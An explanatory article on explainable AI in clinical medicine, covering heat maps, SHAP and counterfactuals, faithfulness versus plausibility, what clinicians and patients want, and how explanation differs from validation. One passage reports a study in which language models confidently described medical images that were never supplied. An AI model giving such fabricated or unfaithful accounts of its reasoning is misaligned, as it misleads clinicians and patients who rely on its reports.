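# Explainable AI in clinical settings: its goals, its difference from validation, and the criticisms of post-hoc explanations

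## What is an explanation of a medical AI system?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to give people an understandable account of why an AI system produced a particular output. In medicine, interest in the field grew with deep learning, which can predict disease accurately from scans and records but does not produce readable reasons for its predictions.

*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. The 121-layer network was trained on a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. For each new X-ray, it returned a probability of pneumonia and, as an explanation, a heat map, which is a colour overlay marking the areas that contributed most to the result. On 420 test images, the network reached an F1 score of 0.435 (F1 combines the share of alarms that were right with the share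 of cases caught, and 1 is perfect). Four radiologists averaged 0.387, though the best of them reached 0.442. These scores measured agreement with the other readers' labels, which were taken as the truth without laboratory confirmation.

The F1 score evaluates only the prediction, which is the probability. Rajpurkar and colleagues gave examples of the heat map, which is an explanation or an attempt at one, but did not score it.

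### Kinds of clinical AI

CheXNet is an image classifier, a system that takes a scan, photograph or microscope slide and outputs a label or a probability, sometimes with a marked location. Such a system might flag a bleed on a head scan or a nodule in a lung. Imaging still dominates the regulated market. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by the end of 2025, and radiology accounted for 77.5% of those from the last three years.

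Risk scores use data from the patient's record, such as age, diagnoses, laboratory values and earlier admissions, and usually produce one number, such as a 20% chance of readmission within a month. Hospitals use predictive models most often to forecast how inpatients will fare, according to ASTP (2025), the US government's office for health technology policy. In 2024, 71% of hospitals told ASTP that they had predictive models built into their record systems, up from 66% the year before.

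Language models, the newest of these systems in everyday practice, take a question in ordinary words and return prose. The prose often contains reasons as well as an answer, which makes these systems look as if they explained themselves. Their spread has been very fast. Researchers in Boston followed about 950,000 US clinicians on OpenEvidence, a question-answering service for medical staff, and found that monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, as Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reported. About half of the questions concerned clinical decisions, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Three of the study's co-authors work for OpenEvidence, which also provided the data, according to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*

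### Why a deep network is opaque

In the 1960s, programs that interpreted electrocardiograms followed if-then rules written by people (Basile, Villaschi and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*). A cardiologist who doubted a result could, in principle, look up the rule behind it. Machine-learning algorithms infer their own rules from examples instead of following written ones.

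CheXNet's training shows what that means in practice. The network took an X-ray, shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, and returned a probability *p* of pneumonia. A formula then measured the error:

loss = −w₊ · y · log(p) − w₋ · (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

Here *y* is 1 if the X-ray is labelled as pneumonia and 0 otherwise, and the two weights *w* compensate for the rarity of pneumonia in the training images. A confident wrong answer produces a large loss. An optimisation procedure then adjusted the network's parameters, the numbers that govern its arithmetic, to reduce the loss, and repeated this over many batches of images. The formula doesn't refer to lungs or any other part of the picture, so the network can learn any pattern that reduces the loss.

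The resulting model is a very long calculation that anyone with the code and parameters can run to obtain the same probability. It is hard to find a reason for that probability in the calculation, because a single parameter usually doesn't represent anything a radiologist would recognise, such as a shadow in the lower lobe. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review of the field, attributes the difficulty to the millions of nonlinear parameters, which make direct inspection impractical. A model is called opaque, or a black box, when people cannot follow its route from input to output even with full access to it. Commercial secrecy is a separate obstacle. A company can keep even a very simple formula secret, and in that case disclosure would solve the problem entirely.

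Risk scores can be opaque too. Many combine the outputs of numerous small decision trees, and Basile and colleagues warn that such an ensemble can become a black box even though a clinician could follow any single tree.

### Kinds of explanation

One way to avoid opacity is to build an inherently interpretable model, which is simple or structured enough that its own workings serve as the explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts tumour grade from the area of the cell nuclei, the number of dividing cells and the density of glands. A pathologist can see what each measurement contributes to the prediction and can dispute it.

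The other response is to keep the opaque model and apply a separate procedure after training to produce a post-hoc explanation. CheXNet's heat map, computed from signals inside the trained network, is one example. For a risk score, the usual tools are SHAP and LIME, which give each input, such as a creatinine level, a number meant to express its contribution to the prediction. Written rationales are harder to classify, because the same language model may produce both the answer and the reason for it. Aktas, Durak and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for radiologists, caution that such rationales may also be post-hoc, giving a believable path to the answer without regard to how the model reached it.

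Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one prediction for one patient, for example that kidney function accounts for most of a man's predicted 20% readmission risk. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many patients, for example that earlier admissions weigh more than any other input across a hospital's caseload. Both statements can be true of the same model. A doctor treating a patient mostly wants a local explanation, while a hospital deciding whether to buy the system has more use for a global one. Innani and colleagues found that most explanation methods in pathology are post-hoc and local.

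Some researchers distinguish "explainable" from "interpretable", while others treat the words as synonyms. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, attributes this split more to the habits of different disciplines than to any shared theory. Those who separate the terms do so differently. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* reserves "interpretable" for models a person can understand directly, but uses "explainable" for both built-in and added explanations. Many technical authors use "explainable" only for models with a post-hoc method attached. Clinical ethicists tend not to distinguish the terms. *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare*, a review of 33 papers, found that the papers used all these words without clear distinction. From here on, "interpretable" describes a model whose own workings people can follow, "post-hoc" describes an explanation added afterwards, and "explainable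 AI" covers both.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can satisfy its reader and still be wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness, terms now common in the field. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what drove the model's output. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a framework by researchers at the FDA, gives the example of a pneumonia detector whose heat map is plausible because it highlights the part of the lung where a radiologist would look for pneumonia. The map is faithful only if that part of the image affected the model's estimated probability of pneumonia.

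An explanation that is faithful to the model may not seem plausible to a doctor, and a plausible one may not be faithful. Aktas and colleagues note that some models for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) have relied on the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. A heat map that highlighted the drain would be faithful, and although any radiologist would find it absurd, it would expose the fault. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is harder to catch. One example image in the CheXNet paper comes from a patient with a pneumothorax and a chest drain already in place, and the radiologist's caption credits the network with detecting the abnormal lung. The caption may be right, but a coarse patch of colour over that side of the chest could look much the same if the network had based its score on the drain.

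Written reasons can be tested more cleanly, because an experimenter can remove what they refer to. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, about images without supplying them. On average, the models confidently described visual details without mentioning that anything was missing more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions of the kind common in testing, most models did so in 90% to 100% of cases. When asked 200 times each about missing X-rays, brain scans, heart tracings, pathology slides and skin photographs, Gemini-3-Pro tended to report disease, and its most common findings included heart attacks and melanoma.

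When a model describes an X-ray that nobody uploaded, the finding it describes cannot have contributed to its diagnosis. The answer may have come from the wording of the question or from general knowledge of which diseases are common. Asadi and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between descriptions written with and without an image, so a reader could not tell this from the text. They also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays with the images removed. On a held-out test, it outperformed the large image-reading models, and it outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average. In some cases, its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

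The missing image is an extreme case, chosen because the model's explanation is then certain to be unfaithful. It doesn't show how often a model's explanation of a real X-ray is faithful. Developers can also train models to make this error less often. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a change to the training objective, tried on ten base models, that teaches them to decline when there is no valid image. The remaining failures were concentrated where valid and wrong images are hard to tell apart. This training would help the doctor whose upload failed, but it doesn't ensure that the reasons a model gives when it does receive an image are the ones that determined its answer.

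A radiologist can judge at a glance whether an explanation is plausible, but testing whether it is faithful requires an experiment on the model, such as covering the highlighted region and checking whether the predicted probability falls. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that every available test of faithfulness is a proxy that rests on its own assumptions, that conclusions can vary between tasks and models, and that the problem remains open. Jacovi and Goldberg thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case in high-stakes decisions. Their example was a judge who mistakes a convincing explanation of a reoffending score for the true one, and a physician with a convincing heat map is in much the same position.

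### What an explanation is not

People often mistake transparency for explanation, though the term often refers to disclosure about how a system was built and tested. FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of principles issued in 2024 with the Canadian and British regulators, treats transparency as the wider idea. It covers a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic, meaning the basis on which it reached a result. Explainability, in these principles, is the degree to which a person can understand that logic. A manufacturer can therefore disclose nearly everything about a device without explaining its results. For example, the CheXNet paper describes its detector's data, training procedure and test results, including a comparison with four radiologists, but a reader still can't tell why a particular patient scored high.

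Papers disagree more about whether an uncertainty estimate counts as an explanation. Lago and colleagues include confidence ratings among the forms an explanation can take, and Innani and colleagues list a calibrated probability (one that matches how often the disease really occurs) as an example of explainability. Aktas and colleagues separate uncertainty from explanation, which is better justified. Uncertainty can be estimated, for example, by running several independently trained models on the same scan and measuring how much their answers differ. A large difference is a good reason to call in a second reader, but it only indicates how far to rely on the prediction and doesn't show what in the scan produced it. Two patients can receive the same 60% probability of disease with the same margin of error, one because of a faint shadow in the lung and the other because of a marker that the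 hospital prints on its films.

An explanation can also be what doctors ordinarily mean by the word, an account of why the patient is ill. In many clinical settings such explanations aim at intervention, as *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) points out. Philosophers and physicians have not agreed on whether explanations from medical AI must meet the same causal standard or whether good performance may suffice. An explanation of the illness is most easily mistaken for an explanation of the AI system when the system is a language model. If asked why a patient with pneumonia is confused, the model may correctly reply that infection and low oxygen can both cause confusion. A clinician can check that explanation against a textbook, but it does not necessarily describe how the model arrived at its answer.

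Reading an explanation of a risk score or an image classifier as an explanation of the patient's condition can reverse cause and effect. For example, a faithful explanation might show that a chest drain raised the model's predicted probability of pneumothorax. That may be exactly right about the model, but in the patient, the lung collapsed first and the drain was inserted to treat it. Removing the drain might well lower the score, but it could seriously harm the patient.

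## What are explanations meant to achieve, and for whom?

Advocates of explainable AI hope that explanations will persuade doctors to adopt useful systems, help them notice wrong predictions and teach them how a model behaves. They also want explanations to justify decisions, reveal bias, inform patients and suggest new medical knowledge. An explanation that achieves one of these goals may fail at another. In *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, an editorial introducing 15 papers, Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) treat faithfulness, user comprehension and patient benefit as separate properties that each need their own evidence. The table lists what would count as evidence of success for each goal.

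| Goal | Who mainly wants it | How an explanation should help | What would show that it had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and adoption | Developers, hospitals, clinicians | Doctors who recognise the reasons become willing to use the system | Doctors follow correct advice more often and wrong advice less often |
| Catching an error in one case | The treating clinician | A strange reason alerts the doctor to a wrong prediction | Doctors overrule more wrong predictions than they do without the explanation, and no more correct ones |
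| Understanding the model | Clinicians, hospitals | Users learn which inputs matter and where the model is weak | Users can predict the model's output for a new patient |
| Justifying a decision | Clinicians | The doctor can offer a reason beyond the score | Colleagues who read the reasons can tell sound decisions from unsound ones |
| Detecting bias | Developers, regulators, patients | Reviewers can see that a model relies on a suspect input | Reviewers find a known bias and raise no alarm about a fair model |
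| Informing patients | Patients | A plain account lets patients weigh the advice | Patients can say how certain the result is and what their options are |
| Discovering medical knowledge | Researchers | A pattern in the model suggests a hypothesis | An independent experiment confirms the hypothesis |

### More trust and warranted trust

*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) reports that researchers regard the lack of explanations as one of the main barriers to clinical AI. The reasoning is that a doctor who sees familiar evidence behind a prediction will be more willing to act on it. But more trust benefits patients only if the predictions the doctor trusts are correct.

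Suppose an AI system reads 80 of 100 scans correctly. Without explanations, doctors follow 60 of the correct answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. With explanations, they follow 78 correct answers and 18 wrong ones. Their trust has increased, since they follow the system 96 times instead of 70, but they also accept eight more errors. A better explanation might lead them to follow 78 correct answers and only four wrong ones. That would be appropriate reliance, but a hospital that only counted how often doctors followed the system would rate it lower, because they followed it 82 times instead of 96.

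Trust in a model can also come from evidence that it performs well. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, call this extrinsic trust and distinguish it from intrinsic trust, which comes from reasoning that the user finds sensible. They interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic who tried a model that uses questionnaires to estimate which of four treatments suits a patient. The psychologists liked seeing which answers counted for and against each prediction, but they trusted the model only for low-risk work, such as screening before an interview, and also asked for data from continuing evaluation.

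In *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six healthcare professionals and collected 41 questionnaires. Clinical validation and algorithmic bias ranked above explainability as factors in trust, although the professionals consistently asked for explanations. The sample is small, but the result suggests that building trust may be the wrong main reason to promote explanations.

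Stan and colleagues recommend testing whether explanations produce warranted trust by comparing people's performance with and without explanations while keeping the AI's predictions the same. They would measure how well users detect errors, whether they accept and reject advice appropriately, how long they take, and their workload, along with their opinions.

### Errors, understanding, bias and discovery

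A doctor can use a local explanation to check a single prediction. Suppose a high risk score triggers an alarm, and the explanation attributes most of the score to a very high potassium level. Blood cells that burst in the sample tube can cause a falsely high reading, so the doctor can repeat the test before starting treatment. This works when the error shows up in the explanation. But a model may also rely on sensible inputs and still underestimate a patient's risk because its training data contained few similar people. In that case, even a faithful explanation could reassure the doctor about a wrong prediction.

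Understanding a model's general behaviour requires different information. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) describes an interview study on AI for prostate cancer in which pathologists asked how conservative or liberal the tool's decisions were and what data its developers had trained it on. A heat map of one slide shows neither, but a manufacturer could document both on a single page.

Bias is also easier to look for across many patients. If a global explanation showed that certain postcodes raised a risk score, reviewers would have a reason to compare the model's errors between social groups. A model without suspect inputs could still be biased, because ordinary medical data can carry information about income or ethnicity. In discussing an experiment on synthetic patient records, Stan and colleagues warn against assuming that an interpretable model treats groups fairly.

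Researchers who hope to learn medicine from a model also face the problem that an input can raise the score without causing the disease, as with the chest drain. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* gives the example of a sepsis alarm that an explanation tool attributes mainly to low blood pressure. The attribution would look the same whether sepsis or a drug had lowered the pressure, so at most it gives researchers a hypothesis to test by other means.

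### What clinicians ask for

For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten intensive-care and emergency doctors at a children's hospital in Toronto. The intensive-care doctors imagined an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about. The emergency doctors imagined a triage system that ranked an apparently well patient as high risk. Both groups saw explanations as a way to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues.

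The doctors wanted to know which variables had produced the prediction, how certain it was and what information about the patient the model lacked. In intensive care, they also wanted to see what change in the patient's condition had led to the alarm. Examples of similar earlier patients seemed useful for working out a diagnosis but too slow to use in an emergency. One senior emergency doctor said that if a model departed from the clinical protocol for unknown reasons, "we are going to be nervous". Still, whether they kept using a tool would depend heavily on whether its predictions repeatedly proved right for their own patients. Most of the ten doctors already knew something about machine learning, so their requests may be more technical than those of an average doctor.

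Legal worries also influence what physicians want to know. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) notes that physicians already order extra tests and refer patients to specialists to protect themselves against negligence claims. Whether an explanation helps to justify a decision is harder to establish than whether doctors think it does. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) records a question to clinicians about whether the output and explanation would help them justify their decisions. A doctor could answer yes because the explanation was convincing, even if the decision was bad.

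More recent work has found strong demand for explanations but little enthusiasm for some common types. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 people, of whom 15% were medical students and the rest physicians. Most participants (88%) agreed that it was important for AI to explain its diagnosis. They then rated eight explanation formats, along with a diagnosis that had no explanation, on a scale from 1 to 5. The best was a box around the suspected disease combined with a written report, which scored 4.18 for understandability. A heat map alone scored 2.73, below the 3.24 for no explanation, and was also rated worse than no explanation for speed.

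These ratings concern the form of the explanations. Wagner and Schlippe made some of the examples themselves by adding boxes and reports to public X-rays, and did not test whether the explanations were faithful to a model. They included a wrong diagnosis for every format, and across all formats 50% of participants trusted the false diagnoses. Even with the top-rated combination, 32% of the participants' own diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. Participants made the most false diagnoses with heat maps, but each format had only one correct and one incorrect case, so a harder X-ray could account for the difference.

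Haas and colleagues interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that warns of decompensation, a dangerous worsening of heart failure. The model calculated a patient's risk from seven blood values, and the staff saw three explanations of the same prediction:

- A SHAP bar chart gave the contribution of each blood value.
- A table of counterfactual explanations listed changes in the blood values that would have altered the prediction.
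- A rule, produced by a method called Anchors, named two blood values that were enough to put the patient in the high-risk group.

Twelve of the 15 staff ranked the SHAP chart first, mostly because they could read it quickly. Ten remarked that it agreed with their own clinical judgement. Ten criticised the two-value rule for offering too little, and one said, "I don't need the AI to restate it." So the staff wanted an explanation to both match what they knew and add to it.

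The counterfactual table was the most easily misunderstood. Six participants initially read its rows as successive measurements of the patient, but each row was a separate hypothetical case. Others thought the table could be clinically dangerous. It showed that a higher haemoglobin level would lower the predicted risk, and one cardiologist feared that this might prompt someone to give a transfusion, which would be the wrong treatment. All participants judged the same prediction, so the interviews could not show whether any format would help them recognise an error.

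Some of the mismatch between explanations and users comes from developers. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use and act on an output within their existing work, whereas the experts focused more on providing technical characteristics and performance figures.

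### The case for explainability

In *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2020), Amann, Blasimme and colleagues examined explainability from technological, legal, medical, patient and ethical perspectives. According to the summary in *Clinicians' Voice*, they concluded that healthcare needs explainability and stressed the interaction between professionals and AI tools.

The strongest argument for explanations is that they can help doctors apply a model's predictions to individual patients. A test may show that a model is right about 95% of patients, but a doctor has to decide whether the patient in the room is one of the other 5%. Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that a model with acceptable average performance can make significant errors about individuals. The doctor also often has information that the model lacks, and to combine it with the prediction, must know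 what the prediction already takes into account. If a risk score already reflects a patient's kidney disease, a doctor who raises the estimate because of the kidneys counts the disease twice. If the score leaves the disease out, failing to adjust for it would be just as wrong. The doctor cannot determine which is the case from the model's overall accuracy.

Patients also have a claim to reasons. Ploug and Holm (2025) argue in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* that current methods serve patients poorly, but they agree that "Computer says No!" would not be a good reason for refusing someone treatment.

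This is a good argument for giving doctors and patients reasons, but it supports post-hoc explanations only to the extent that they are faithful to the model. If an explanation wrongly indicates that kidney disease played no part in the score, the doctor will double-count the disease, and with more confidence than if there had been no explanation.

### What patients want to know

Patients appear to value explanations highly when asked about them in general terms. The news site Refractor reported on a survey in which 70.2% of patients wanted AI whose steps users could see, even if it were somewhat less accurate. Only 4.4% supported diagnosis by AI alone, and 72.9% wanted clinicians to make the final decision. It is hard to tell from these answers how much accuracy a sick person would actually give up. Most post-hoc methods also don't provide what these patients asked for, since a list of important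 inputs doesn't show the steps of a calculation.

Ploug and Holm argue that whether an explanation is good depends on what puzzles the person asking. They imagine a patient who asks why a scan required a contrast agent. A professional could correctly reply that the agent reflects sound waves and makes blood flow visible. But if the patient wanted to know whether the doctor suspected cancer, or whether the agent had side effects, this reply would not answer the patient's question.

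They identify three kinds of puzzlement that can follow a diagnosis made with AI advice. A patient facing a major decision may want to know how certain the diagnosis is, and the answer has to cover both the AI's accuracy and the doctor's reasons for following it. A patient surprised by the diagnosis, perhaps because a neighbour with the same symptoms received a different one, wants to know why it is this disease and not the one they expected. Feature scores for the predicted disease often don't explain why the alternative is less likely. A suspicious patient may ask who developed the system, whether it is racially biased or whether staff know how to use it, and an account of the model's internal workings would not settle those questions.

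Ploug and Holm go too far when they describe current explanations as general accounts that do not address the individual case. The SHAP chart in the German interviews explained one patient's prediction, and LIME, one of their own examples, is also a local method. Counterfactual explanations can answer some questions about why a model did not give a different result. Ploug and Holm's list of patients' questions also comes from their own analysis, not a survey. But their main argument doesn't depend on these points, because even a perfectly faithful local explanation would leave out the doctor's reasoning, the evidence of accuracy and the developer's commercial interests.

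Ploug and Holm think that an explanation of any kind may be the wrong remedy for suspicious patients. A patient who believes a diagnosis is mistaken needs an effective way to contest it, which in some cases may include a right to a second opinion.

Patients and doctors may also prefer different forms of explanation. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report, describes a study based on clinical scenarios. Physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations about causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual reasoning than the physicians were. But satisfaction is a poor guide to whether patients are well informed. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, fluent AI explanations can persuade laypeople of a wrong diagnosis, and this effect is much weaker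 in people with clinical training.

### How the goals conflict

Giving each person a separate explanation can address some of these differences. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* suggests that an endoscopist may need to see where a lesion is, a pathologist may need evidence from the tissue, and a patient needs to know in plain language what the result means and whether it changes their options. Haas and colleagues propose a layered display for clinicians that shows a SHAP chart first and counterfactuals on request.

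Separate displays don't help when the same explanation has to serve opposing goals. A developer who wants doctors to adopt a system has reason to choose explanations that match what they expect, as the cardiologists' favourite chart did. But a doctor can only catch an error if the explanation sometimes looks wrong. Choosing the format that users like best could therefore remove details that should make them hesitate.

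Similarly, the goal of discovering new patterns can conflict with the goal of giving clinicians explanations that feel familiar. One of the papers that Stan and colleagues introduce describes a model trained using existing knowledge about the frequencies of heart sounds, so that its explanations fit physiology better. This may make the explanations easier for a cardiologist to accept, but it could also make the model less likely to learn a useful pattern that physiologists have not yet described.

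Patients need explanations simple enough to follow, but each simplification can make them less faithful. Ploug and Holm point out that patients often receive an account simplified twice, first by the explanation method and then by the doctor. To make the account clearer, the doctor may leave out weak or contradictory evidence that the patient would need to challenge the diagnosis.

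## How does explaining a prediction differ from validating a model?

An explanation is meant to show why a model produced a particular output. Validation measures how well the model performs on patients it was not trained on. Shi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound*, point out that success at one does not guarantee success at the other. A model can perform well at a new hospital while its explanations remain unstable, and an explanation method can pass its technical tests on a model that nobody has tested outside the hospital where it was built.

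### How often a positive result is right

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. A network such as CheXNet returns a probability, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a result counts as positive. A lower threshold catches more cases but produces more false alarms.

The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises performance over all possible thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

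A doctor with a positive result in front of them needs a different number, the share of positive results that are right. This is called the positive predictive value (PPV), and it also depends on prevalence, meaning how common the disease is among the patients tested:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose two hospitals use the same pneumonia detector, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, on 1,000 patients each. In the first hospital, 34% of the patients have pneumonia. The detector flags 306 of the 340 who have it and 66 of the 660 who don't, so about 82% of its positive results (306 of 372) are right. In the second hospital, 1% of the patients have pneumonia. The detector flags 9 of the 10 who have it and 99 of the 990 who don't, so about 8% of its positive results (9 of 108) are right.

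If both hospitals ran the same X-ray through the detector, the network would perform the same calculation and produce the same heat map. The heat map would not show a doctor in the second hospital that the alarm is probably false.

The two prevalences are close to real ones. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, rebuilt CheXNet and trained and tested versions of it on a total of 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana. They trained one version on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH together and set the threshold at each site to catch 95% of cases. Its positive results were right 49.1% of the time at Mount Sinai and 1.5% of the time at the NIH. Its specificity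 was also lower at the NIH, but even with the specificity it had at Mount Sinai, only about 2% of its positives at the NIH would have been right.

### How a model can score well for the wrong reason

The version trained on both sites reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two sites combined. When Zech and colleagues tested it on each site separately, its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

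They then ranked the patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, ignoring the X-rays, and obtained an AUC of 0.861. AUC measures how often a patient with pneumonia is ranked above a patient without it. About 91% of the pneumonia cases in the combined data came from Mount Sinai, while about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from the NIH. In most of the pairs that AUC compares, therefore, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH, so a network that recognised the hospital could rank them correctly without detecting any disease.

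A second network, trained to recognise the hospital, correctly identified more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each of these two sites. Heat maps showed that it used the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right, but it didn't need them. When the researchers divided an image into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. Information about the hospital was therefore spread over most of the picture, and a heat map that highlighted the lung could look reasonable even if the network had picked up traces of the scanner or of image compression there.

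The external test in Indiana gave a lower AUC of 0.815. To test whether differences in prevalence were responsible, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two sites. When 5% of patients at both sites had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 internally but 0.641 in Indiana, so a developer who had only the internal results would have chosen the network that performed worse externally.

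The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases. The prevalence at Mount Sinai also depended partly on labelling, because reports there that only raised pneumonia as a possibility counted as positive. Performance doesn't always fall at a new site. It dropped significantly in only three of the study's five main comparisons between internal and external tests.

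### What each step of validation establishes

| Step | What researchers do | What a good result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test | Run the model on new patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data | The model has learned more than the individual training cases |
| External validation | Run the unchanged model on patients from another hospital, population or period | Its performance carries over to that setting |
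| Calibration | Compare predicted risks with how often the outcome occurred | Doctors can take a predicted 20% risk at face value |
| Subgroup analysis | Measure errors separately by age, sex, ethnicity or type of disease | The average does not hide poor performance in the groups examined |
| Reader study | Have clinicians read the same cases, either in competition with the model or with its help | The model matches clinicians, or improves their accuracy, under test conditions |
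| Silent trial | Run the model on current patients but hide its output from staff | The model works with the data that the hospital produces day to day |
| Randomised trial | Use chance to decide which patients or clinicians get the model | Using the model improves care or health |
| Monitoring | Keep measuring errors after the hospital adopts the model | Performance has not deteriorated |

Researchers can repeat calibration and subgroup analysis on every new set of patients, so these are not really stages. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends roughly the same order for the rest, but adds a small clinical study between the silent and randomised trials to see how staff use the model.

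Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2021) applied several of these steps to a hip fracture detector in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*. They had trained it on 45,786 images of single hips from an Australian hospital. Its AUC was 0.994 in the internal test, which used another 4,577 hips from the same hospital's emergency department. At the chosen threshold, it found 94.5% of the fractures and correctly cleared 99.1% of the hips without fractures.

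In the reader study, five radiologists read 400 of the X-rays, half of which showed a fracture, on diagnostic monitors. Their combined AUC was 0.969, against 0.994 for the model. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the radiologists, because they didn't have the patient's history and the analysis counted only "definitely fracture" as a positive answer. A radiologist who suspected a fracture and wanted another scan was scored as having missed it. The study did not test whether doctors would do better with the model's help.

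The external validation used 81 X-rays from Stanford. The AUC was still 0.98, but at the same threshold the detector found only 75% of the fractures, down from 95.5% in the reader study. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues judged that missing one fracture in four would have made it unusable there. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay high even if a new setting lowers everyone's score and many patients with fractures fall below the threshold. To find at least 95% of the fractures again, the researchers had to lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001, which also reduced the specificity from 100% to 87.8%. They had no good explanation for the shift in scores.

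The model did about as well as the radiologists or better across both sexes, all age groups and nearly all types of fracture. But when a radiologist went through its errors one by one, he or she noticed that several involved patients with abnormal bones. Six of the 400 X-rays showed severe deformities of the hip joint or Paget's disease, which disturbs the structure of bone. The model got half of those six wrong, compared with 2.5% of all cases. Six is too few for a reliable error rate, as the researchers acknowledged, but a hospital could use the finding to decide which patients to test next. The researchers also examined heat maps, which often left fracture lines on the outer edge of the bone unmarked even when the diagnosis was right. This made them suspect that the model was less robust than a human reader, but the heat maps couldn't show how often it would fail.

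Calibration matters most when doctors and patients use the predicted risk itself to make a decision. *Artificial Intelligence in Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia* gives the example of a model that estimates a patient's risk of harm from a drug at 30% when the true risk is 10%. Such a model may rank patients perfectly and still lead many to refuse a useful treatment. Accurately listing the factors behind the 30% estimate would not correct the error.

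Researchers often check calibration by plotting how often the outcome occurred against the predicted risk. The ideal slope is 1. *Individualized Prediction of Recurrence Following Uterine-Preserving Pelvic Organ Prolapse Repair* explains that a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too moderate. Several of its models distinguished higher-risk from lower-risk patients well but still needed recalibration before clinical use. The slopes for the pneumonia networks were much further from 1. Zech and colleagues found a slope of 0.047 when a network trained at Mount Sinai made predictions for the NIH, and 10.4 when a network trained at the NIH made predictions for Mount Sinai.

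All of these tests can use old records. Real use involves time pressure, interruptions and missing information, and *TRIAGE*, a paper on how to report and assess clinical AI, warns that offline results can greatly overstate a model's reliability under such conditions. A silent trial can check this safely by running the model during real care while hiding its predictions from clinicians. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, where a model predicted the length of stay for each of 1,052 admissions over six months in 2024. If staff had seen that a child was likely to leave early, they might have planned for an early discharge and so made the prediction come true.

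Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports on a review that found no formal guidelines for running such trials in hospitals, and practices that varied widely. Some of the trials reviewed used measures without clinical value, and others gave no details of how the model performed in the clinic.

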